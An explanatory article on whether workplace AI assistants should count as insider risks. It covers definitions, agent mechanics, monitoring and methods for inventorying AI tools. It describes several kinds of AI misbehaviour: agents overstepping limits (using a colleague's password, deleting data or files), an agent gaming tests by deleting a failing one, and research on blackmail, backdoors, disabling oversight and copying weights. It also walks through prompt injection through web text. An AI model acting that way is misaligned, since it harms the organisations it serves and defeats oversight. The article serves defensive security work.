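# AI Assistants Inside Organisations as an Insider Risk

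## What insider risk means and what AI assistants do at work

Insider risk is the chance that authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or premises leads to harm, intended or not. An insider is anyone with that access, such as an employee, a contractor or a printer technician. Passwords and firewalls are designed to let insiders through, so they do little against this risk, and security teams run separate programmes for it. Organisations have now begun to give the same kind of access to AI assistants, which are software built on a language model that works for staff. Many security teams treat these assistants as insiders too, though people in the field disagree about whether the word fits software.

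The best-known official definitions are American. In October 2011 President Obama ordered federal agencies that use classified computer networks to set up programmes against insider threats, and a policy of November 2012 defined the terms. Both texts appear in *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) from the National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body that the order created. The policy defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource. The insider threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The word "unwittingly" extends the definition to the analyst who mislays a classified file as well as the analyst who sells one.

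*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition. It includes people who used to have access and people who only have knowledge of the organisation, such as its pricing or weak points. The harm can come from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020), from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, uses much the same idea. It covers the possibility that someone will use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that could hurt the organisation.

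"Insider threat" and "insider risk" differ slightly in meaning, although official usage is loose. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly the same words that the task force used for "insider threat". Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) separates the two, defining the risk as the potential for loss if an insider threat comes about. By that definition, an organisation can lower its insider risk without suspecting anyone, by reducing the damage a given person could do.

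None of these definitions requires bad intent, so practitioners sort insiders by how the harm arises. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Morey Haber of the access-control vendor BeyondTrust groups them as malicious, negligent or compromised.

A malicious insider abuses access on purpose. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites his case alongside that of Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed counterintelligence information to a foreign state.

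Insider harm can also come from carelessness. CISA gives the example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. The agency calls this an accident and uses "negligence" for people who know the rule and ignore it, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door.

A compromised insider is someone whose account has been taken over by somebody else. For example, an employee types her password into a fake company login page, and an attacker then signs in as her. CISA has no separate category for this and counts clicking a bad link as an accident. A separate category is still useful because, after the click, an outsider who means harm controls the account. Haber says many ransomware campaigns now begin this way. Rex Booth of SailPoint, which also sells identity software, adds in the same collection that when someone uses valid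 credentials, it is very hard to distinguish malice, a mistake and a stolen account.

### The parts of an insider-risk programme

The US government's insider threat programmes are the best documented, and they have the usual components in their most extensive form. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how agencies can meet twenty-six minimum standards. A private company would normally do less on each component.

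Organisations vet people before giving them access. A cleared federal employee has gone through a background investigation and a formal decision on the clearance, and the checks continue afterwards. Under the 2012 policy, the material that programme staff may weigh alongside unusual network behaviour includes reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts, financial disclosures and, where applicable, polygraph results.

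Least privilege limits what an insider can misuse by giving each account only the access its task needs, so a payroll clerk can open salary records but not source code. Haber would also have permissions expire when the task is over, which vendors call just-in-time access (and which his company has an interest in selling). Least privilege works whatever the insider's intentions are. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, CISA's revised guide of September 2026 similarly describes an effective programme as one that controls and tracks access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions.

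The federal standards require agencies to be able to monitor what users do on every classified network. Software records log-ins, printing, the use of removable drives and other activity, and triggers flag whatever looks anomalous. To decide what is anomalous, analysts need a behavioural baseline, which is a record of the account's normal activity. Even a good baseline leaves a lot to judgement. In Alger's collection, Mika Aalto, whose company Hoxhunt sells security training, describes two employees whose downloads look the same, although one is downloading 50 files for a weekend presentation and the other is downloading 50 files to steal them.

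The standards require that staff know about the monitoring. Cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the records could be used against them in a criminal, security or administrative proceeding, and a banner on the network repeats the warning. So the monitoring is partly meant to deter people, apart from anything it detects.

Human resources and legal staff do work that software cannot. HR holds disciplinary files, payroll records and requests to take outside work, any of which might change how an analyst interprets a large download. Lawyers advise on the wording of the agreements and banners, and on whether an inquiry complies with privacy law and whistleblower protections. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends including both in the group that designs a programme, along with privacy, civil liberties and whistleblower-protection officials. CISA gives similar advice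 to infrastructure operators and to state and local governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

New cleared employees receive training within 30 days on how to recognise and report worrying behaviour, and they repeat it every year. After a report or an alert, programme staff make a preliminary inquiry and, if it supports the concern, refer the matter to security, counterintelligence, an inspector general or law enforcement. These measures assume that most employees wish the organisation well, and Carnegie Mellon University calls insiders' goodwill essential to minimising intentional risk.

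### How a workplace assistant works

Insider-risk guidance has so far included little about AI systems that have access to company systems. CISA's 2026 revision adds material on AI, but it concerns people who use AI to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model needs ordinary software around it to open a file or send an email. This software assembles everything the model reads: standing instructions from the developer and the employer (such as "never change the main copy of the code directly"), the user's request, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs.

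When a step requires something outside the text, the model writes a short passage in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads the text, including the new result, and produces the next step. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer with no tool call, the software reaches a set limit, or a person intervenes. The whole sequence of steps in a task is called its trajectory.

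Some tools, such as a command line, run on the same machine as the assistant. Others are connectors, which let the assistant read from or write to another system, such as a mail store or an internal database. A connector to a protected system needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the holder may use the system. The credential may belong to the employee who instructed the assistant or to a service account, which is an account for a program. In either case, the receiving system checks the credential but cannot check why the model produced the request.

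Suppose a software developer asks an AI assistant to "find out why last night's build failed and fix it". A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and runs tests on it. The task might go as follows.

1. The assistant's software sends the request, the instructions and the list of tools to the model. Unless the company runs the model on its own machines, this text goes to the model provider's servers.
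2. The model produces a call to the build server for a list of last night's runs. The connector attaches a token and sends the call, and the reply shows one run that failed during testing.
3. A second call to the build server fetches the log of that run, which is several thousand lines long. Near the end, a test of invoice dates stops with an error in a date-handling library, a package of code that people outside the company maintain.
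4. The next calls go to the code host, the service that stores the company's source code. Nobody has touched the invoice code for weeks. But the file that lists outside packages accepts any version of the library, and the build picked up a new release overnight.
5. A search of the public web finds the library's release notes, according to which the new version renamed a function.
6. On the developer's machine, or in an isolated copy of the project, the assistant edits the invoice code and runs the tests from the command line. One still fails. The model reads the error, produces a second edit and runs the tests again, and this time they pass.
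7. The assistant sends the change to the code host as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review before it joins the main code. The pull request starts a new build, and the assistant posts a summary in the team's chat channel.

The developer's one-sentence request involved the model provider, the build server, the code host, the public web, a working machine and the team chat. The assistant only read until step 6, but what it read determined its edits, and a stranger had written some of that text on a public website.

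With an assistant that only answers, the developer could paste the log into a chat window, get back an explanation and a suggested edit, and decide whether to make the edit herself. Many workplace assistants fall between the two, with connectors that can search mail and documents but cannot change them. These assistants cannot act on their own answers, but they can still cause harm, for example by quoting a confidential document to someone who should not see it.

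An AI agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little or no approval of each step. The same product can be an agent or something closer to an adviser, depending on its settings. Coding assistants commonly offer a setting that pauses for permission before each edit or command, and a user who gets tired of clicking "yes" can often turn it off. If the developer in the example did this, her assistant would become an agent, with the same model and credentials as before.

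Some organisations with strict access rules already use AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built on it by personnel may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Elsewhere, staff also adopt AI tools without their employer's approval or knowledge, a practice known as shadow AI.

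Prompt injection happens when someone places text in material that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows that text as an instruction. Instructions, requests and tool results all reach the model as text, so if the library's release notes contain a line telling the reader to upload a password file, the assistant might follow it in step 5 as if it came from the developer.

Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or deployer intended. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as goals, and accompanying behaviour, that deviate from those intended. If training had rewarded the agent in step 6 for passing tests by any means, and it deleted the failing test when the developer wanted working code, that would be a small case of misalignment.

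A model can also do harm by mistake, without an attacker or a deviant goal. If it misreads the log in step 3, it may then try to fix code that was not broken, using valid credentials throughout.

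## Whether an AI assistant counts as an insider

Some security practitioners already use the word "insider" for software. In Security Magazine, Haber defines an insider threat as a risk from an individual with legitimate access, and counts "machine identities and AI agents operating with delegated privileges" among those individuals. SecureWorld reports that Booth also includes AI agents. Both men work for security vendors that gain from a broad definition.

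The fullest argument for the wide definition is in the June 2026 memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Their five-step argument concerns the US government and its contractors.

1. Authorised access to an organisation's resources makes someone an insider.
2. Insider harm can be unintentional.
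3. Government agencies now give AI models authorised access.
4. The models can use that access to do harm.
5. Agencies should therefore treat the models as a source of insider risk and extend to them the measures that already cover staff.

For the third step, Pistillo and colleagues point out that models now run on the Department of War's classified networks. They also count knowledge as a kind of access, since someone with a "special understanding" of an organisation can find its weak points. The department has reportedly used its own data to fine-tune (further train) existing models, so a model might contain sensitive information even without a connector to the system that stores it.

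In the fourth step, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviour that researchers have seen in tests to the categories that officials use for people. A model that secretly sent classified material to an outsider could be responsible for a leak, one that tampered with a task could be committing sabotage, and one that copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another machine could be committing theft. Other behaviour, such as covertly gaining access to a restricted tool or disabling oversight, would make the harm worse. Pistillo and colleagues also include ordinary mistakes, because an accidental disclosure, known as a spill, is still an insider incident.

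### The gap in the rules and the proposed remedy

Most of the American rules on insider risk refer to "a person", and the manual for cleared contractors defines insiders as "personnel". An agency could fully comply with these rules without considering its AI models. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap. They add that models may pose a higher risk than staff because insider-risk programmes for staff are already in place.

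The gap is probably narrower than that suggests. An agent that works through an employee's account leaves traces in the same network logs as the employee, and least privilege limits the account regardless of who or what uses it. But measures designed for people, such as the background investigation and the signed agreement, do not apply to the agent.

Pistillo and colleagues make three recommendations. Agencies should test each model adversarially, by trying to provoke it into misusing its access in conditions that resemble its job. They should monitor deployed models continuously, and report and block harmful actions promptly. They should keep strengthening controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both the tests and the monitoring. A full programme would also specify in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. Apollo itself does the kind of testing described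 in the first recommendation, although that doesn't make it bad advice.

### Whether access is enough

Official definitions support the first two steps. NPSA, the UK's National Protective Security Authority, reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider concern access and leave out malice. It also wanted to distinguish everyone with access from the individuals who become a threat. Under that distinction, calling an assistant an insider means only that it has access.

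Access alone does not make software an insider. A nightly backup script can read all of a company's files and, with one wrong line, overwrite them, but companies don't put backup scripts into insider-risk programmes because the scripts do the same thing every time. Pankit Desai, who heads the security company Sequretek, writes in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a traditional service account generally supports a defined process, while an AI agent may interpret instructions and choose its actions. The case for treating an agent as an insider therefore depends on its freedom to choose its actions as well as its access, and is weaker for an assistant that can only search a few folders and answer questions.

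The second step departs from ordinary usage. SANS Institute's *Decoding Insider Threat* observes that most people think of an insider threat as a trusted individual who causes harm on purpose. Someone who uses the term that way will reject the memorandum's conclusion, but the disagreement will be about the term's definition.

The wider definition lets Pistillo and colleagues include AI models without first deciding whether a model can intend anything. But their categories still depend on intention. They define a leak as a deliberate disclosure to the media and list "intentional lying" among the behaviours of concern. An investigator who cannot establish what a model intended cannot say whether it leaked a document or spilled it. The document is disclosed either way, but the investigator would look for a motive behind a leak and a faulty procedure behind a spill.

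### Whether the comparison with employees holds

Pistillo and colleagues say the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. In their conclusion, they make a broader claim by applying the phrase to the models themselves. The narrower claim about risk is reasonable if it concerns damage, because deleting a database causes the same loss whether an administrator or an agent does it.

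The comparison is much weaker for prevention. Insider-risk programmes rely on employees having careers, colleagues and a fear of dismissal or prosecution. A warning banner deters an employee because she has something to lose. An assistant has no salary to lose and no foreign travel to report. Training may make a model reliably cooperative, but a manager can't maintain that cooperation as she would an employee's loyalty, by treating him fairly or noticing that he has become resentful. The memorandum's measures for people include engaging those who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act", but none of its three recommendations for AI models is equivalent.

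Employees also hold back without being made to. Desai notes that an employee may have permission to do something and still recognise that it is outside her job, whereas an organisation can't assume the same of an agent. An organisation may also have a great many agents. Defence personnel had built about 100,000 on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to press reports cited by Pistillo and colleagues. If many agents run on one model, they may share a flaw, while a dishonest employee is usually one person.

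An AI model is easier to manage than an employee in some ways. A tester can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, which would be impractical with an employee, and an administrator can withdraw its access without a disciplinary hearing.

The fourth step also depends on how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in deployment. Much of the evidence for sabotage and blackmail comes from AI developers' experiments on their own models, and some comes from Apollo. These tests are contrived. In Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, for example, simulated agents with conflicting goals sometimes resorted to blackmail. This shows that a model can blackmail when such a conflict is present, but not how often the conflict arises in an ordinary office. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned behaviour in controlled adversarial settings does not necessarily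 mean that models will behave the same way once deployed, and they present the tests as a reason to prepare.

They also cite three press reports of incidents outside the laboratory. An agent deleted the emails of an AI safety researcher at Meta, a coding tool wiped a software company's database, and another agent erased a user's hard drive after misreading an instruction to clear a cache. All three incidents destroyed data, but none involved blackmail or espionage. They still support a modest version of the argument, because the official definitions include careless damage. A security team can accept that agents need the controls it applies to insiders without believing that any model is scheming.

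### The narrower "agentic insider threat"

Researchers use the insider label in different ways. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy rather than to human intent. It counts compromised agents as part of this risk because they work under valid credentials and their actions can look legitimate.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" much more narrowly, as an agent that acts against human intent because its training produced a wrong goal, with no outside attacker. Such an agent passes safety tests and performs correctly under monitoring. Its misalignment appears only in new situations, at a larger scale or in conditions unlike its training.

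Chu compares this agent to an employee who has sincerely adopted a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and says such people are the most dangerous human insiders. Chu gives no example, and the best-known cases look different. Hanssen, for example, knew what the FBI wanted and worked against it.

Chu then claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because "by definition" the agent behaves correctly under evaluation. This is true only because the definition excludes every agent that a test has caught, so it does not show whether testing is worthwhile. An organisation needs to know what share of misaligned agents its tests would miss, and it can learn this only from experiments.

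The claim has some empirical basis, since Chu cites work in which this kind of failure survived standard safety training. Such a failure can therefore be hard to remove, but it may still be possible to find beforehand. One form of the threat is a dormant backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In the same survey, Chu recommends addressing this through research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers could inspect those workings before deployment, so the claim applies at most to tests that only observe behaviour.

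Chu also concludes that organisations should rely less on testing and more on monitoring after deployment, but this follows for only part of the category. Chu says that monitoring can't detect a dormant backdoor, because there is nothing unusual to record until the trigger appears, and even then the response may look normal. Monitoring is more useful against alignment drift, in which an agent with long-term memory gradually departs from its intended behaviour over many sessions. Chu cites simulations suggesting that behaviour diverges markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats the figure as a rough order of magnitude.

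Neither form fits the definition well. A backdoor is often the work of an attacker, and drift happens after training. The category usefully describes a hard research problem, but a company that defined AI insiders this way would leave out agents that follow injected text and agents whose failures had already appeared in testing.

### Other ways to classify an assistant

Several vendors argue that AI agents don't need a category of their own. Cosgrove (2026), chief marketing officer of the security vendor Mimecast, argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, if an assistant shows an intern the salary file, the fault is that the intern's account could already open it. The remedy is to correct the permissions, which would be worth doing even if the company had no AI.

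Aviv Nahum reaches a similar position in a commentary for SC Media (2026). He says AI has exposed that many insider-risk programmes could never explain why someone was performing a task. He draws on a model of programme maturity by Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, in which programmes advance from fixed rules about data to investigations of behaviour. Nahum argues that one programme can then cover both people and agents, because the question for both is what they do and whether it is a concern. He heads Above Security, an insider-risk vendor, so a single programme suits his business. In practice he differs little from Pistillo and colleagues, who also want to adapt the existing measures.

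Much of an agent's risk comes from the access it inherits, but the same permission can carry a different risk when an agent holds it. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* reports that 96% of employees do not fully use the access they have. Many excessive permissions were harmless mainly because nobody used them, but an agent with the same permissions can run continuously and try all of them. Prompt injection also adds a new route for misuse, because text in a document can now trigger actions without any employee reading it.

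Assistants can also be a supplier risk. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* argues that a vendor's agent belongs in both categories because it is an external product with an insider's privileges. The e-book describes "recursive trust", in which one agent calls another and passes on some of its access. For example, a company's finance agent might request market data from an outside pricing service. The service then starts its own agent, which works inside the company's network with the finance agent's credentials, although nobody at the company has vetted it. Palo Alto Networks sells security for the accounts such agents use, but the example doesn't depend on its products.

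Treating an assistant as a supplier's product brings in the purchasing and legal teams, who can ask the vendor which other agents its product calls and require notice when the model changes. An insider-risk team would have little reason to ask about model changes, because nothing comparable happens with employees. Whether an agent is an insider also depends on whose systems are in question. In a case involving a Medicare portal, one organisation's agent was an outsider to another.

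Legislative proposals in the United States mix these categories. An amendment submitted in June to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls for guidance to help AI contractors reduce "insider threat, espionage, and other personnel-related security risks". In this amendment, the insider is still a person and the AI system is what needs protection. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that senators have proposed an Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act that would also cover what models do. Contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", along with their own security practices. They would also have to report worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding it material. The bill classes model behaviour under insider threat but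 places the duty on the supplier.

A fourth possibility is that a misbehaving assistant is a faulty program. An advantage of this view is that nobody needs to guess at motives. Engineers try to reproduce the failure, restrict what the program can do and ask the vendor for a fix. ITWeb's *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* quotes Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella in support of an engineering approach that surrounds unpredictable models with predictable systems and human controls. In the same article, JJ Milner, who runs the AI company Global Micro Solutions, says that agents are more like users than applications and that organisations should manage them through their identities.

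The two views can be combined. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed AI INSIGHT Act that would let federal civilian agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit each to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off. These resemble the controls for insiders, yet the bill's sponsor describes an agent as a "potential target for adversaries". Treating an agent as a faulty program works less well once an organisation starts responding to an incident. Someone can fix an ordinary bug by correcting a line of code, but an agent may behave differently whenever its context changes, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

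### Four cases

**An employee misuses an assistant.** A sales manager who is about to join a competitor asks his company's assistant to collect every customer's prices into one file, and it does. He is a malicious insider under any of the definitions, and the assistant is his tool. The security team needs to investigate him rather than the assistant, using the record of his requests, and then HR and the lawyers need to deal with him. The inherited-access view is useful here because it leads the team to also ask why a sales manager could reach every customer's prices.

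Misuse can also be careless, or even permitted. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. The chatbot needed no access to the agency's systems because a person with access gave it the documents.

**Injected text steers the assistant.** Suppose the software developer's assistant from the earlier example follows a planted line in the release notes and uploads a password file. This resembles a compromised insider, except that the attacker never took over an account. Resetting the developer's password would not stop the next attack. The security team has to replace the passwords in the file and find the planted text, and it should limit where the assistant can send data.

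Under the memorandum's definition, the assistant caused insider harm unwittingly. Chu's definition excludes the case because there was an outside attacker. The classification makes a practical difference to the developer because the upload is logged under her name, and investigators who recognise only human insiders will look at her first.

SC Media's article on least privilege describes an employee who tires of waiting for approval, links a free chatbot to the shared company drive and tells it to "organise" his files. It reorganises everyone's files, not just his, and deletes the ones it treats as duplicates. The employee is a negligent insider in CISA's sense if he knew he needed approval. The assistant's status is less clear. It could access the drive, but nobody entitled to grant that access had done so, so it is doubtful that the assistant was "authorised".

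The faulty-program view is the most helpful for dealing with the damage itself. The company restores the files and cuts the connection, and asking about the chatbot's loyalties would not help with either. If the company later approves an assistant for the drive, it can start with read-only access.

**The assistant exceeds its permissions to finish its task.** An assistant has to produce a sales report before a meeting, but its account cannot open one of the databases. It finds a colleague's password in a settings file, uses it and delivers the report on time. The nearest human equivalent is an employee who borrows a login to meet a deadline.

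The database would show no sign of a fault in this case, because the password was valid and the query worked, and the user may be pleased with the result. The insider classification is most useful here because it depends on whether the agent used its access for an approved purpose, whatever the result. Chu's definition would cover the agent only if the behaviour came from its training and earlier tests had missed it. If the developer had seen the behaviour in testing and released the model anyway, the definition would not cover the agent, although the database's owner would have the same problem.

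The security team would change the password, remove it from the settings file and find out what else the agent had opened. It would also need to check every other agent that runs on the same model, because those agents are more likely to have done the same thing than the colleagues of an employee who borrows a password.

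## How organisations find and list the AI tools in use

A security team that needs to check every agent running on a particular model can find them in an inventory, a maintained list of the organisation's AI tools with their owners, access and purpose. In the playbook for its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says an inventory should let people quickly look up details such as when a model was last refreshed and how many models the organisation has deployed. Even a simple count can be difficult, because people disagree about what to count.

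### What counts as one tool

Suppose a company buys an office assistant from one supplier. The assistant runs on two models and has connectors to six systems. Employees have used it to build 35 agents. The company's video-meeting software also has a new button that summarises calls. The purchasing department would count one AI product, because it bought the meeting software years ago for other reasons. An engineer might count two models or six connectors. A security analyst might count 37 tools: the assistant, the 35 agents and the summary button.

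Listing tools by product helps purchasing staff negotiate contracts, and listing them by model helps engineers when a supplier reports a flaw in one. Insider risk depends on access, so the best unit for tracking it is a deployment, meaning one assistant or agent with its own combination of purpose, credentials and connectors, and one person who answers for it. Each deployment's record includes its model and connectors, so the team can still search by them.

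An agent built by an employee needs its own record if it has access or a purpose that the main product's record doesn't cover. Many such agents are very simple. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a session on building agents that draw on a single document, such as the instruction on dress and appearance. A thousand such agents could share one record, but an agent that reads a mailbox and sends replies should have its own.

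AI features inside existing software are easy to leave out of an inventory because nobody has to buy or install anything. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Brandon Dixon describes human resources staff at an unnamed hospitality company who uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta AI. Dixon co-founded Ent, which sells security for computers and other devices. If the hospitality company's inventory had listed WhatsApp as a messaging app, the entry would have become wrong even though nobody there had changed anything. Organisations should therefore list a feature when it sends data somewhere new or lets the software do something it could not do before.

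Some agents start other agents to do part of a task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that operators can't always see these sub-agents. Listing a sub-agent that exists for two minutes is of little use, so the record for the main agent should state whether that agent can start others and what access it can pass to them.

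### What a record contains

NIST suggests including documentation, incident response plans, links to source code, contact details for the people involved and data dictionaries, which explain what each item of data means, in an inventory. This list suits a model that the organisation built itself, but an agent's record also needs to show what the agent can access. The following invented record is for the coding assistant that repaired a failed build in the earlier example.

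| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Build-repair agent, invoicing team |
| Owner | Lead developer, with the team's manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Find out why a build failed and propose a fix |
| Model and supplier | A coding model on the supplier's servers; the team chooses when to change version |
| Credentials | The developer's own token for the code host and team chat; a service account for the build server |
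| Connectors and tools | Build server, code host, team chat, web search, command line on the developer's machine |
| Data classes | Confidential source code, internal build logs, made-up customer records for tests |
| Read or write access | Reads the build server and the web; reads the code host and can propose changes there; posts in one chat channel; reads and writes on the developer's machine |
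| Other agents | Cannot start any |
| Logging | The company keeps tool calls for 12 months; the supplier keeps the full text for 30 days |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model, a connector or the owner changes |

The credentials field should list each credential and where the company stores it, but never the password or key itself. Otherwise, anyone who stole the inventory would also get into the systems on it. The access field describes what the team meant to allow, but the agent may have wider access. Through the command line, it may be able to open any file the developer can, including files with saved passwords.

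Recording a tool's owner matters most when that person leaves. In TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, Rob Juncker of the security vendor Mimecast describes an employee who built a research agent and gave it their own credentials. The agent copied the organisation's entire file store to a cloud storage account. When the employee left, the security team didn't disable the account, and the agent kept running until monitoring tools picked up an unusual number of automated requests. Juncker gives no names or dates, so nobody can check the story. A company can easily catch such agents by comparing the owners in its inventory with HR's list of leavers every week.

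Data classes can also be harder to fill in than they look. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom's security business, in which a military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness data and deployment information. Someone asks which units are most likely to have problems in the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the organisation's weak points, although none of the documents contained one. If an agent combines several sources, its owner should therefore consider how sensitive its answers could be as well as how sensitive each source is.

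### Where to look for tools

Sign-on records are a good place to start. In many organisations, staff log in to outside services with a company account, and the identity system records each service. When an employee gives a new tool permission to read her mail, the system also records the tool's name, the permissions and the date. Old permissions are worth checking, because a tool that an employee tried once two years ago may still be able to read her mail. But sign-on records omit chatbots that staff use with a personal email address and scripts that connect with a key instead of a login.

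Network logs show which internet addresses the company's computers contact, and an analyst can search them for known AI services. This can reveal the use of personal accounts, but most of the traffic is encrypted. Unless the company decrypts it, the analyst usually can't tell whether someone used a personal or an approved account, or whether they asked a harmless question or uploaded a contract. Staff who work from a phone or a home connection may bypass the company network. AI features inside other products are also hard to spot, since a message to a chatbot in WhatsApp may look like any other WhatsApp traffic.

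Device-management software can list the programs and browser extensions on each company computer. Extensions matter because many can read whatever page is open, such as a customer database. A scan can also find a model that runs entirely on a laptop and produces no network traffic. It won't find tools on personal devices or tools that staff open as ordinary web pages. If an engineer has written an agent as a short script, the scan may show only that the computer has Python, a common programming language.

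A security team can look for agents like that by scanning the company's code for the keys that model suppliers issue, the suppliers' programming libraries, and settings files that connect an assistant to tool servers (programs that offer tools to assistants in a standard format). A search for keys alone tends to find the careless teams, because careful ones keep their keys in a separate vault. Code scans also miss agents that staff build without writing code.

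Agents built without code are more likely to appear in a supplier's admin console, where the customer's administrators can typically see users and connectors, and sometimes the agents that staff have made. A good console may give a nearly complete record for one supplier's product, but it doesn't cover products from other suppliers.

Purchase records and expense claims show the tools that employees bought with company money, but not free tools or AI features that a supplier added to an existing licence. They are also a poor measure of scale, because an invoice for an office suite looks the same whether staff have built one agent or ten thousand.

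Finally, an organisation can ask its staff. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a free chatbot on her own phone may leave no trace in any company system, so her answer may be the only evidence. Staff can also explain why they use a tool, which no log records. But they can't report AI they don't recognise as AI, and they have little reason to report a tool they expect the company to ban. Some won't know there is a policy. In a survey by KnowBe4, which sells security training, only 18.5% of employees were aware of their organisation's AI policy, according to TechTarget. A company would probably get more honest answers if it promised not to punish anyone for past use and offered an approved alternative.

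### Estimating how many tools are missing

An organisation can estimate how many tools it has missed by comparing the results of two methods. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch to see how many have tags.

Suppose a company finds 60 AI tools in its sign-on records and 50 through a staff survey, and 30 tools appear on both lists. The sign-on records therefore contain 30 of the survey's 50 tools, or 60%. If they contain the same share of all the company's tools, then 60 tools are 60% of the total, and the total is 100. As a formula, if the two methods find *a* and *b* tools and *c* tools appear on both lists, the calculation is:

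Estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different tools, which leaves about 20 that the company hasn't found. With numbers this small, the standard 95% range for the total is roughly 84 to 115 tools, even if all the assumptions hold.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two methods are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. An approved assistant usually appears in the sign-on records, and staff are happy to mention it in a survey too. A chatbot on a personal account doesn't appear in those records, and staff may not mention it either.

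Suppose the company has 200 tools, and 100 of them are personal accounts that neither method can find. The two methods could still produce lists of 60 and 50 tools with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 100. The formula leaves out every tool that neither method could have found. When two methods tend to find the same tools, the estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum.

The estimate is too high when the two methods tend to find different tools. Sign-on records mostly contain tools with company accounts, while expense claims mostly contain tools that employees bought themselves. If the lists had 60 and 50 tools but only 5 in common, the estimate would be 600, even if the company had only 150.

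Poor matching can also inflate the estimate. One list may give a product's brand name and the other only its internet address. If an analyst failed to match 10 of the 30 shared tools in the original example, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 150.

A company can reduce these problems by choosing a few teams at random and examining them closely, with interviews as well as logs. If the examiners find 40 tools and the inventory already contains 28 of them, the inventory covers roughly 70% of what those teams use. The calculation is the same, but choosing teams at random makes the examiners' list much less dependent on the inventory. This method still misses tools that staff also hide from the examiners.

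### Figures on shadow AI

Published figures on shadow AI are a poor substitute for a company's own count. Both figures that TechTarget reports come from vendors that sell products to control shadow AI.

The first is from Netskope, which sells software for monitoring the use of cloud services. According to TechTarget, Netskope found that 47% of employees use personal generative AI accounts at work. The article doesn't explain how Netskope measured this or specify whether the figure covers all employees or only those who use AI. The figure also counts people, so it doesn't show how many tools an inventory would miss. Some employers may allow personal accounts, in which case using them isn't shadow AI.

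Harmonic Security, which sells data protection for AI tools, reported that 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files uploaded to generative AI tools contained confidential company information, including source code, credentials, and employee or customer data. TechTarget presents the figures as covering generative AI tools in general, so they may include uploads to tools the employer had approved. They also depend on what Harmonic counts as confidential. If all source code counts, a software company would have a high rate even if its developers were following the rules.

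Juncker then used these percentages to estimate the daily leak from an organisation with 100 users who each send 20 prompts a day. 4.37% of those 2,000 prompts is 87, close to his figure of 80. But he also said that about 400 sensitive files would leave the organisation every day, which is roughly 22% of 2,000. The 22% applies to files, not prompts, so his figure would be right only if nearly every prompt came with a file. If staff attached a file to one prompt in ten, they would upload 200 files, of which 44 would be sensitive.

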